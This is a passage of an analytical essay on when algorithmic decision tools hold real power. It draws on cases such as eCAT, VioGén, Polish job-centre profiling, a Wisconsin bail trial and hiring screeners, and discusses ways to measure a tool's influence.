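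So far Diella has probably had very little real authority over tenders. In August 2026, almost a year after the appointment, Rama said it would eventually help to monitor purchases and evaluate bids, but IntelliNews found that the government had still not fully explained how. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Rama presented Diella as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Even Diella's formal authority is doubtful, since the decree empowered Rama.

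The title did affect Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice Diella uses. She had agreed to appear as the website's assistant but not as a minister, and she says people in the street now call her Diella and think she is part of the government. She sued for €1 million. Ta Nea reports that a Tirana court refused to suspend Diella but let her case go ahead. The government denies misusing her likeness.

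### Software that fixes the order of reasoning

The US Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) holds no office, but disability examiners must use its screens and required fields when they first decide a claim. It takes them through the five steps the law sets out for judging whether someone is disabled. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, points out that it also fixes the order in which examiners consider evidence and the options they see at each stage. The software then produces the official explanation of the decision, which judges read if the claimant appeals.

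With version 9.0, the agency reconfigured eCAT so that examiners could no longer use Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a determination, but it did not change the regulation. The agency described this as preventing examiners from using the rule "inadvertently", so the change may well have stopped a common mistake and made decisions more lawful. But examiners also lost the ability to apply the rule, rightly or wrongly, and defend that choice, however well they knew the case.

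The formula (1 − *E*)*e* does not capture this kind of control. If an examiner studies every file thoroughly, *E* is 1 and the formula gives the tool zero real authority, even though eCAT has already narrowed what she can conclude and how she can explain it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed superior chooses among all the projects, whereas the examiner chooses among the options on the screen. The software also shifts control upwards, from examiners to the people in the agency who configure it, much as Bovens and Zouridis found in the Dutch student grant system.

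Talbert's opinion article doesn't report how many claims were decided differently because of eCAT. His second example gives a better idea of how large such effects could be. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the option to recommend "release" from the software that assesses whether to detain someone, and one study he cites estimated that this cut releases by half. Since releases did not stop altogether, officers evidently could still let people go, but they did so much less often once the software no longer recommended it.

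Someone judging power by title would pick Diella, which has no visible effect on who wins a contract, and overlook eCAT, which shapes how an examiner must explain every initial claim she decides.

### The right to overrule

A defender of such tools can accept these calculations and still deny that people have lost power. The recruiter who approved 855 recommendations unread could have opened any of those files. Morriss's point that people have an ability whether or not they use it seems to support this view. Aghion and Tirole also distinguish rubber-stamping from forbearance, in which a superior chooses to intervene only in important matters. A recruiter who never overrules the tool might be exercising forbearance.

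American administrative law further supports the view that a superior can know less than a subordinate and still keep control. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that Congress and the courts have long supervised agencies that know much more than they do. Congress limits what it delegates and must give an agency an intelligible principle to follow. Courts require the agency to consider the whole record and to give its true reasons, not ones it invented afterwards. A judge can enforce these duties without knowing whether a pollution limit is correct.

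The recruiter doesn't know which of the 855 recommendations to overturn. She could reverse some at random, but that would probably make the shortlist worse. Her power to overturn them therefore gives her little control over what happens to any particular applicant. Forbearance requires knowing which matters are minor, and she can't know that about files she hasn't read.

Caputo's courts avoid this problem because the agency has to supply material that a non-expert can check. Aghion and Tirole's model also allows for this. They call information "hard" if the other party can verify it and "soft" if she can only treat it as a suggestion. In one variant, an uninformed superior refuses to approve anything until the subordinate gives her hard evidence that rules out the worst projects. A bare score of 64 is soft information. If the tool reports that an applicant lacks a required licence and shows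 the line of the application it relied on, the recruiter can check that in seconds.

A right to overrule can therefore be enough if the reviewer gets grounds she can check, has time to check them and can act on what she finds. Some laws on human review try to specify such conditions, but the conditions are easy to lose. eCAT, for example, structures the record that a court would check, so a line of reasoning that the software excludes leaves no trace there. The Australian aged-care assessors didn't even have the right to override. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption that the formal presence of a human satisfies accountability, and note that a regulator can order a company to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether it has obeyed.

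The defender's argument is stronger when applied to the company as a whole. Its managers may know nothing about the 855 applicants, but they can compare the tool's choices with a sample of applications that recruiters read in full, and then change the proxy or cancel the contract. This gives them control over the policy even though nobody controls the individual decisions. They keep that control as long as they could do without the tool.

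### When a delegation cannot be taken back

Aghion and Tirole's treatment of costly reversals helps show how a superior can lose that control. Suppose stopping a project once it has started costs her *c*. She reverses a mistake only when more than *c* is at stake. Aghion and Tirole call this "contingent delegation", and their examples include impeaching a president. If *c* grows until it is larger than anything ever at stake, she will never reverse a decision again, even though she still has the right to and nobody has decided to give that right up.

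For an institution that uses a tool, *c* is largely the cost of doing the work some other way. If reading an application takes six minutes, a thousand applications take a hundred hours, or about two and a half weeks for one recruiter. A company with four recruiters can read them itself when it suspects that the tool has gone wrong. If it has since let three recruiters go, it may keep using the tool despite its suspicion. The Dutch student grant agency was moving towards having no caseworkers.

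People who stay may also lose the skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, looked for this at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate in examinations done without AI during the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

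Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The study doesn't establish that the AI caused the fall, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign examinations to the earlier and later periods. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, against 795 in the earlier one, and busier doctors may find less. Even with the AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had managed alone a few months earlier. Either the doctors' own detection had fallen by more than the AI improved it, or something else had changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients. Three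 months is also too short to show whether the fall would last.

If the cause was a loss of skill, regular practice hadn't prevented it, since the doctors were still doing almost half of their examinations without AI. In the terms of the model, using the tool now would lower *E* later, and a hospital couldn't restore it just by giving the doctors more time. The result may not carry over to reading job applications, which is a different skill from spotting growths on a video screen.

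Dependence on the vendor also raises *c*. A company may have years of scores that only the vendor's software can interpret, and managers who plan their hiring around those scores. States face the same problem on a larger scale. Engin and colleagues describe governments with formal authority over digital systems that run on infrastructure they don't control, and consider the problem especially severe in the Global South. Albania's "minister" runs on technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026). A government in this position can dismiss its supplier, but it may have to hire another that it depends on just as much.

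### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry from single institutions to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. A firm that needs workers has to offer them something, and a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers can't ignore them entirely. If AI systems take over more of this work, votes and laws may remain, but people lose the leverage that came from being needed.

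Each step can be sensible by itself, since a firm that refuses to automate may lose to one that doesn't. The losses can also reinforce one another. Companies that earn their money with few employees can use it to lobby for weaker rules, and a state that depends on those companies for revenue has less reason to resist. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence this way, without any AI system seeking power or anyone planning it.

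The argument is hard to test because no society has reached the degree of automation it concerns. States funded by oil revenue instead of taxes offer a partial comparison. Many of them treat their citizens as dispensable, which supports the argument. Norway doesn't, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. This suggests that being needed is only one source of people's influence, and that institutions built while people still have leverage can outlast that leverage.

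Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a case for permanent disempowerment has to show more than extensive delegation. People who have delegated a lot may still have effective rights to decide, alternatives to the systems they use, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The case has to explain how each of these would stop offering a realistic way to regain influence. Kulveit and colleagues give a plausible account of how people's influence would weaken, but their claim that nobody could restore it needs more support than they provide. People who saw their influence shrinking would have a motive to act while they still had some, and they could use AI systems to help them.

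Whether an institution can go back to having people do the work depends partly on what other institutions have done. The company that let three recruiters go can hire three more, because other employers still train recruiters and read applications. If nearly all employers had bought similar tools in the same few years, the company would have nobody to hire, and no employer would have decided with that consequence in mind.

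## How to measure a tool's share in a decision

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a tool's real authority depends on how often the recruiter has studied a file well enough to judge it herself. Companies rarely record that. Their software logs which applications the tool passed, what the recruiter clicked and who got the job, so any estimate of the tool's share in a decision has to start from those records. There are several ways to estimate it, and they give very different results for the same vacancy.

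### Four measures on one vacancy

*Reach* is the share of decision subjects whose cases the tool settles with no person looking. In the hiring example it settles 950 of 1,000, so its reach is 95%. An outsider can work this out from a description of the procedure. But reach doesn't account for what would have happened to the 950 without the tool. If 300 of them lacked a licence that the job legally requires, any recruiter would have turned them down too.

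*Narrowing* is the tool's share of the reduction from many candidates to one. The tool cuts the field from 1,000 to 50, a factor of 20. The recruiter then cuts it by a factor of 10 and the panel by a factor of 5, and 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000. Logarithms convert these factors into amounts that can be added. Each halving of the field is one bit, so picking one person from 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The tool accounts for log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, which is 43% of the total. The recruiter accounts for 33% and the panel for 23%.

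*Changed outcomes* are the results that would have been different without the tool. Suppose recruiters would have interviewed five particular people if they had read all 1,000 files, but the tool removed three of them. The tool changed three of the five interview places, or 60%. As a share of applicants, the change is 0.6%, because three people lost an interview and three others gained one, which is 6 people in 1,000. Both figures are correct, but a vendor would probably quote the smaller one.

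The recruiter's *override rate* can overstate how much she supervises the tool. If she rejects 4 of the 50 recommended applications as plainly unsuitable, the rate is 8%. But the tool also rejected 950 applications that she never saw and couldn't override. Over all 1,000 outputs, the rate is 0.4%, and all four overrides removed applicants from the list.

The table compares the screening tool with a filter that keeps 50 applications at random and with software that lists all 1,000 alphabetically for a recruiter who reads every one.

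| Measure | Screening tool | Random filter | Alphabetical list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Narrowing | 43% | 43% | 0% |
| Interview places changed | 3 of 5 | 4.75 of 5 on average | 0 of 5 |
| Override rate on the shortlist | 8% | probably higher | nothing to override |

The random filter scores as high as the screening tool on narrowing, because narrowing measures how many people leave the pool, not why. It also changes more interviews. Each of the recruiters' five favourites has only a 5% chance of passing, so the filter removes 4.75 of them on average. A large number of changed outcomes can therefore mean either that a tool applies a strong standard of its own or that it applies none.

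We can tell these two possibilities apart by changing the tool's standard. As with the school lottery, running the random filter again leaves everybody's chance at 5%. If the company switches the scoring tool from predicting length of stay to predicting appraisal marks, the chance for applicants with career gaps might rise from 2% to 6%.

The number of outcomes the tool changes should also be compared with how much recruiters disagree with each other. If a second recruiter reading the same thousand files would have chosen only three of the same five people, then switching recruiters changes two places, and the tool changes only one more than that. The tool's effect may still matter more in the long run, because over a hundred vacancies the preferences of different recruiters will partly cancel out, while one tool pushes every shortlist in the same direction.

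### Pivotal verdicts

A tool is *pivotal* in a case if a different verdict from it would have changed the outcome. This is tested for one applicant at a time, with everything else held fixed. The number of pivotal cases can be much larger than the number of outcomes that would have differed with no tool at all.

Suppose the weakest of the five people interviewed would have been the recruiter's 60th choice among all thousand applicants. The recruiter interviews her favourites from the shortlist, so the tool must have dropped the other 55 people in her top 60. If it had passed any one of them, that person would have taken the weakest interviewee's place. The tool was also pivotal for the five who got interviews, because each would have lost her place if the tool had dropped her. That makes 60 pivotal verdicts, although a full human reading would have changed only three of the five interview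 places.

There were only five interviews, but each of the 55 can truthfully say that she would have had one if the tool had judged her differently. All 55 can be right because each imagines a change in her own result alone.

Pivotal verdicts are also easier to find. At six minutes a file, a recruiter can read a random 100 of the 950 rejected applications in ten hours. This sample has a 72% chance of including none of the three people a full reading would have picked, in which case the company might conclude that its tool rejects no good applicants. The same sample would include, on average, about six of the 55 who would have displaced an interviewee. So the company should ask its recruiter whether any rejected applicant is better than the weakest person she interviewed.

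Pivotality gives a misleading answer when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose a company runs two screening tools and drops any applicant whom either tool rejects. If both reject the same applicant, neither tool is pivotal, because changing one verdict alone would not have kept her in. Each vendor can say that its product made no difference, even though the two tools together kept her out. To avoid this, one has to ask what would have happened if both verdicts had been different.

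In the 1940s, Lionel Penrose proposed measuring a voter's power by how often their vote would decide the outcome if everyone else voted at random. On a panel of three that decides by majority, a member's vote decides the outcome when the other two split, which happens half the time. A tool with one of the three votes would have a power of one half. But real reviewers read the same file and often agree. If the two human members agree on 90% of applicants, the tool's vote decides the outcome for only 10%. And if they saw the tool's score before they voted, the score may have led them to agree.

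### Agreement and deference

The log records the same click whether a recruiter defers to the tool or has read the file and agrees with it.

Suppose the tool and the recruiter each judge 90% of applications correctly as suitable or unsuitable, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 81% of applications and both are wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% even if she never saw its output. If she judged every application herself, she would therefore override the tool on about 18%. If she overrides it on only 5%, she is probably deferring to it in most cases. If *d* is the share of applications on which she follows the tool without judging for herself, then (1 − *d*) × 18% = 5%, and *d* is about 72%.

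The calculation is fragile because the recruiter and the tool work from the same file, so their mistakes are probably related. An impressive but false job history might lead both to the same mistake. If they misjudged exactly the same applicants, their decisions would always match, even if the recruiter never deferred to the tool. An override rate therefore means little until we know how often the reviewer would have reached the same decision without seeing the tool's output.

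Researchers can measure a tool's share in a decision by withholding its advice at random. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) write *D*(1) for the decision a person would make with the advice and *D*(0) for the one they would make without it. The advice matters in a case if *D*(1) and *D*(0) differ. Nobody can observe both, because the person decides each case only once. But if researchers choose at random which cases come with advice, the cases with and without it are alike on average, so they can compare the decisions in the two groups. This comparison is close to Dahl's measure of power, with showing the advice in place of "A does *w*".

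Researchers can also plant errors in the tool's recommendations. If a reviewer accepts a recommendation that the file plainly contradicts, she is probably deferring to the tool. Planting errors in real applicants' cases is hard to justify, so most such studies use invented cases, though real systems sometimes produce such errors by accident.

A different method is to have reviewers judge each case before they see the output, and then let them revise. The usual measure is

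weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

If the recruiter first rates an applicant at 60, then sees the tool's score of 80 and settles on 65, the tool's weight is 5/20, or 0.25. This method measures deference case by case, which random withholding can't do. But people who have committed to a view may defend it, so the result could understate how much reviewers defer in an ordinary office, where they see the score before they open the file.

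### Override rates in Spain and Poland

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. Officers ask her a series of questions and enter the answers, and the software produces a score that guides her protection. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes officers checking discreetly on women with the lowest scores from time to time, while women with the highest get an alarm button. Officers can raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Officials gave about the same figure a decade later, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report in The Star.

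*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) concludes from the 95% agreement rate that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and delegate the decision to the system. That may be right, but the rate alone doesn't establish it. VioGén weights known risk factors, and an experienced officer who has just asked about the same factors might often reach the same risk level without the score. The audit also cites a suggestion that officers question the score less when they have more work. If that is true, it is better evidence of deference, because a heavier workload doesn't make the score more accurate.

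The Star also reports that a judicial review covered 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, and that 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. Low scores can therefore be badly wrong, but these figures don't show how much the scores contributed to the deaths. If most women who report violence receive low scores, many of the women killed will have had low scores even if the scores are informative. Measuring the scores' contribution would also require knowing whether officers working without a score would have given those 55 women more protection. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the Spanish government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, so these figures describe the earlier system.

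Poland's job centres had an even lower override rate. From 2014 they sorted unemployed people into three profiles by a score built from 24 data points. The profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for, and people in the third profile got very little. The ministry intended the score as advice, and clerks could override it. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that they did in just under 1 case in 100. Most clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

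The clerks don't seem to have followed the score because they trusted it. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. A manager who looked only at how rarely staff overrode the score would have concluded that they were almost entirely satisfied with it.

In some offices the rate may also have exaggerated the tool's share. HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018), an article from a Berlin internet research institute, describes three ways clerks used the system. Many let the computer decide, others treated the profile as part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected. Clerks matched people's answers to options on a list, so a clerk who wanted a particular profile could perhaps have got it by choosing the right options. The log would then show the output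 as accepted, even though the clerk had decided the case herself. A national rate of 1% is therefore compatible with the tool settling nearly every case in some offices and rather few in others.

### What happened when a judge did not see the score

The best evidence on deference in a real institution comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature, with no deposit, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with other information and recommends either release on a signature or cash bail.

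Researchers gave the judge this material in a random selection of cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the study as, to its authors' knowledge, the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the trial's interim data on 943 cases without the recommendation and 948 with it.

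When the judge saw the tool's recommendation, the decision matched it in 75.5% of cases. When the judge did not see it, the decision matched what the tool would have recommended in 69.9% of cases. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, so the 75.5% figure alone overstates the tool's share in the decisions. The standard error is 2.0 points, so the true average effect probably lies between 2 and 10 points.

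The published counts also show where the change occurred. When the formula recommended cash bail, the judge required it 43% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 52% of the time after seeing it. When the formula recommended a signature, the judge chose a signature 85% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 89% of the time after seeing it. The first shift increased the use of cash bail and the second reduced it by nearly as much, so the judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, and tracking only the overall bail rate would have hidden the effect.

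The 5.6 points are a net figure, so if the judge sometimes made the opposite decision because of the recommendation, it must have changed more decisions than that in total. The design may also have hidden some influence, because a judge who sees the scores in many cases could start to reason similarly in the others, which would make the two groups more alike.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the advice didn't significantly improve how well the judge's decisions matched people's later behaviour. The formula alone would have tended to make worse decisions than the judge, requiring cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. They also found that replacing the judge with a large language model would have reduced accuracy. So in this court a tool could change some decisions without improving them, and the judge was probably sensible to reject its advice often.

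### When people follow advice and when they resist it

Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine "automation bias" and excessive distrust "algorithm aversion". *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reviews research on both. Complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, while having to answer to other people reduces it. These effects may partly explain why a judge in open court defers less to a tool than a clerk with a queue does.

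The paper's own study concerned an American child-protection hotline where a software fault had caused staff to see some wrong risk scores. The fault worked like an experiment with planted errors, though these errors were accidental. Call workers also used other information about the family, and they followed the score less often when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

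People can also be too sceptical of a tool. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants who had seen an algorithm make forecasting mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when it had done better than the human forecaster. A high override rate may therefore come from careful reading or from one memorable error.

An experiment on hiring found much more deference. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 conference paper, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés online. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five job candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version, and the fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. The researchers had matched the four qualified candidates' résumés for quality in advance, and signalled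 race through names and membership of student and cultural groups.

Participants first chose without advice. In later rounds they saw recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely biased. The moderately biased recommendations either matched the rates at which three language models had favoured White candidates in a simulation or reversed them.

For high-status jobs, participants without advice gave White candidates the majority of places 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the tool recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended no White candidates. Moderately biased advice moved the figure to 75% or 25%, depending on the direction of the bias, a shift almost equal to the bias in the advice. In some conditions, the choices of participants who called the recommendations poor or unimportant still shifted substantially.

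The matched résumés make this strong evidence of deference. Participants had no merit-based reason to prefer one group and showed no preference without the advice, so the shift must have come from the tool. But the matching also makes following the tool look more reasonable than it would in other cases. Someone who has four minutes to choose among four equally good candidates has no reason to reject a suggestion unless she notices that the suggestions favour one race. The participants were also online workers with no stake in the hire, and Wilson and colleagues excluded 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%) because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate.

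In experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked participants to judge a teacher's performance. Participants saw a prediction that some believed came from an algorithm and others from a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias in this sense.

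Their second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call *selective adherence*. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm. A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a national scandal over authorities' discriminatory use of an algorithm in childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made officials more alert.

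Selective adherence would make the override rate an unreliable safeguard. Suppose the recruiter overrides 10% of negative recommendations about majority applicants and 2% of those about minority applicants. If the two groups are equally large, her overall rate is 6%, which looks reasonable. Even if the tool treated both groups identically, the procedure would favour majority applicants, because she overrides negative recommendations about them more often.

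Advice seems to have the most influence when the rest of the file doesn't settle the choice, which helps reconcile these results. Wilson's participants had only the recommendation to separate the candidates, and they followed it almost completely. The hotline workers and the participants in the Dutch experiments had other evidence, and the Wisconsin judge had a case to hear. The files of applicants near a cut-off often leave the choice open, so a tool that rarely changes a reviewer's decision overall may still determine the outcome in most close cases.

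Half-hour experiments can't show what happens after a year of use. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more on AI assistance that gave direct answers than on assistance that supported their deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. But it suggests that a company should repeat its measurements, since a reviewer who is independent in the first month may become less so over the year.

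### When only disagreement needs a reason

A procedure can also push people towards a tool's output by making it the default. In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges had to give a reason only if they wanted money bail for one of these defendants.

Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges departed from the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar White defendants. As in the Dutch experiments, people's choices about when to follow the recommendation produced a disparity, but here the people were real judges and the recommendation was lenient. In later work, Albright found that a lenient recommendation made judges more lenient, beyond the effect of anything they learned from the score itself. Her explanation is that judges could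 point to the recommendation if a released defendant committed a violent crime.

But judges could easily depart from the default. Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that the Kentucky law changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly, and that the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Having to give a reason was a small burden because judges could write the same sentence every time.

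The burden can be heavier in an office. If a recruiter disagrees with ten of fifty recommendations and each justification takes fifteen minutes, acting on her own judgment will take two and a half hours that she could save by agreeing. She will probably override only the two or three recommendations she feels most strongly about, and her override rate will fall from 20% to around 5% even though her opinion of the tool hasn't changed.

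Requiring reasons only when a recruiter departs from the tool's recommendation also distorts what the institution learns later. Its files will contain no explanations for the cases in which the recruiter followed the tool, so a manager who reviews them can find badly argued departures but not careless agreement. The Polish clerks' fear of later questions was reasonable under such a system, since anyone who accepted the score did not have to justify the decision.

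To find out how much the burden of giving reasons matters, the company could reverse it for a while, asking the recruiter for a short reason each time she accepts a recommendation and letting her reject without one. If the override rate jumps, much of her earlier agreement came from avoiding the paperwork. The company could also require a reason for either choice, which would take more time but make neither one easier than the other.

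### A sharp line or a matter of degree

All of these measures vary by degree. The tool might remove one, two or three of the recruiters' five favourites, and there is no obvious number at which help becomes power. Dahl's measure and Lazar's account both treat power as a matter of degree. Spatola cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who argue that the legal division between automated and human decisions is too simple, because deference can distort a decision that a person formally makes.

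The case for a sharp line is mostly practical. An institution has to know whether a duty applies to its tool, and it can't carry out a fraction of an impact assessment. Like any cut-off, the line loses information, which is a reason to choose it carefully but not an objection to having one.

The scale has at least one break, between reading some of the rejected files and reading none. If the recruiter reads even one in a hundred, she may notice that the tool penalizes career gaps. If she reads none, she has no way to notice, however able and conscientious she is, so going from one in a hundred to none matters much more than going from two to one.

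Four features of a procedure are plausible markers that a tool has passed the threshold: the tool's outputs change outcomes, people must give reasons for departing from those outputs but not for following them, nobody reviews the refusals, and the people affected or the institution have no other route to a result. The first marker matters most. Suppose software refuses unsigned forms, nobody reviews the refusals, and there is no other way to apply. If every clerk would have refused the same forms, the software has only saved the clerks some work. The other three markers matter because they make a changed outcome harder to notice or undo.

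In border surveillance, agents may have no other way to learn what the tool detects. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) describes towers on the American border that alert agents when software classifies something on camera as a person. The Department of Homeland Security maintains that the towers only give alerts. Froude replies that agents can't scan the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. She calls agents "entirely dependent" on the system, which may be too strong if they also patrol and receive reports, but her point holds for any stretch they watch only through the towers. Agents can dismiss a false alarm after looking at it, but when the software misses a person, no alert prompts them to correct the mistake.

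On these markers, the Wisconsin risk score has influence but probably not much power. It changed a modest share of decisions, and a judge heard every case and often disagreed. The Polish profile is harder to classify because nobody seems to have measured what clerks would have decided without it, but the clerks had little time to override it and reason to fear doing so. The hiring tool changes three interviews in five and nobody reads the 950 refusals, so it is well past any sensible threshold for power. An applicant can still try another employer, though this helps her less if that employer uses the same tool.

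## Screening: who is excluded before a person looks

A screening tool can mistakenly pass an unsuitable applicant or drop one the company would have wanted. When the tool in the hiring example passes someone unsuitable, the recruiter reads her file and may turn her down. If the recruiter misses the problem, the panel may notice it at the interview. When the tool drops someone good, nobody at the company sees her application, so the later steps can't correct the mistake.

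This makes exclusion the clearest case of delegation that amounts to power. In Wilson and colleagues' résumé experiment, most participants followed biased advice, but they could still see every candidate and choose differently. Here, nobody reviews the applicant ranked 51st at all. Most of the 950 dropped applicants lose nothing, since only five of the thousand would get an interview anyway. But if the tool mistakenly drops someone who would have been interviewed, nobody later in the process can correct the error.

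The dangerous mistakes in screening are the ones that end scrutiny. In hiring these are mistaken rejections, while in airport security they are mistaken clearances. If a scanner flags a harmless bag, an officer opens it and finds nothing, but if the scanner clears a bag with a weapon in it, nobody opens it.

### What the institution never learns

Suppose the hiring tool overrates graduates of one university. The company hires a few of them, they disappoint, and someone may adjust the tool. Now suppose it underrates people with career gaps. The company hires none of them, so it never finds out that they would have done well. If the vendor later retrains the tool on data about the company's own staff, the new version will probably repeat the mistake.

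The recruiter could be happy with all fifty applicants on her shortlist even if the tool has dropped everyone with a career gap.

In a 2026 survey by the hiring platform Greenhouse, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people, according to IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren’t filtering out good IT candidates*. The consultancy West Monroe ran an AI candidate-search tool alongside its own manual selection for six months and found that the tool left out people the firm's reviewers preferred. The firm then worked with the vendor to adjust the algorithm, and it now repeats such tests twice a year.

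West Monroe's test could show only which applicants its reviewers would have chosen, and the reviewers may have been wrong too. To learn how rejected applicants would have performed, a company would have to hire some of them, preferably picked at random from below the cut-off. Few companies would do that for a senior job, but one that hires hundreds of warehouse workers a year might be willing to.

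Having a person make the final decision may not help applicants who were already dropped, because that person chooses among those who remain. Vendors often say that a person always makes the final decision, and Money Talks News reports that the video-interview company HireVue says this of its own product. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who studies hiring algorithms, told the same reporter that she doubts many recruiters look at applicants with low scores.

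The number of applications partly supports her doubt. Goldman Sachs received 360,000 applications for 2,600 internships in 2025. At six minutes each, reading them all would take 36,000 hours, or more than seventeen years of full-time work for one person. People do look further down a ranking when the pool is smaller. In one experiment, recruiters shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of a ranking between 18% and 31% of the time.

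### Whether screening is itself a decision

An institution has decided someone's case when it has settled what she will get and no later step will reopen the question. Screening is therefore a decision about every applicant below the cut-off. When the panel later chooses among the five interviewees, it decides only their cases, because the other 995 applicants have already been rejected.

A court that followed *Pintarich*, the Australian tax case, might find that the 950 rejections were not decisions, but the company could not plausibly tell these applicants that it was still considering them.

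A vendor may object that its tool only applies the deployer's criteria, and for some criteria this is correct. If the job requires a nursing licence and the tool excludes everyone without one, the company made that decision when it wrote the requirement.

Other criteria leave much more room for interpretation. A company might ask for "strong communication skills" or for people who resemble its best employees. Two competent recruiters could apply either criterion faithfully and reject different people, so the criterion alone doesn't settle the outcome. In a screening tool, who is excluded also depends on the proxy, the training data or how the model interprets a vague phrase.

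One way to test the objection is to give a tool the same application twice. *Humanless Resources?*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in July 2026, reports such a test. Earlier that year the group's investigators had set up ten identical job listings for a technologist on each of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. They created ten test candidates with the same CV, and each candidate applied to one listing. Afterwards all ten applied to the first listing, in case that made a difference. The investigators repeated the exercise for a legal officer's job.

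Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria, the gaps were large enough to decide whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected. The company's criteria, which were the same each time, can't explain the gaps. For a candidate near the cut-off, this part of the process is a lottery that, unlike the school lottery, nobody chose to hold.

The researchers also had ChatGPT write a CV from the job description. It scored higher than the human-written one on both platforms, even though it named no employers or universities. A recruiter would probably notice this at once, but she might never see the human-written CVs that scored lower.

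These tests covered two products and two jobs, and Manatal describes its AI features as still in beta. ChatGPT's CV may have scored well because it borrowed the wording of the job description, and a person who did the same might have scored just as well. Either way, the platforms rewarded something that no employer is likely to have asked for.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

An American court has considered whether screening software takes part in a decision or only carries one out. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a large vendor of personnel systems, and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. He alleges that its recommendation system screens out applicants disproportionately by race, age and disability. This is a *disparate impact* claim,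 which doesn't require proof that anyone intended to discriminate.

Workday replied that the discrimination statutes apply to employers, and that it wasn't the employer of anyone who applied through its software. Mobley's lawyers answered that Workday was the employers' *agent*, a legal term for someone who acts on another's behalf. The statutes include an employer's agents in their definition of "employer", so an agent can be liable. The defendant and alleged agent is the company Workday, not its software.

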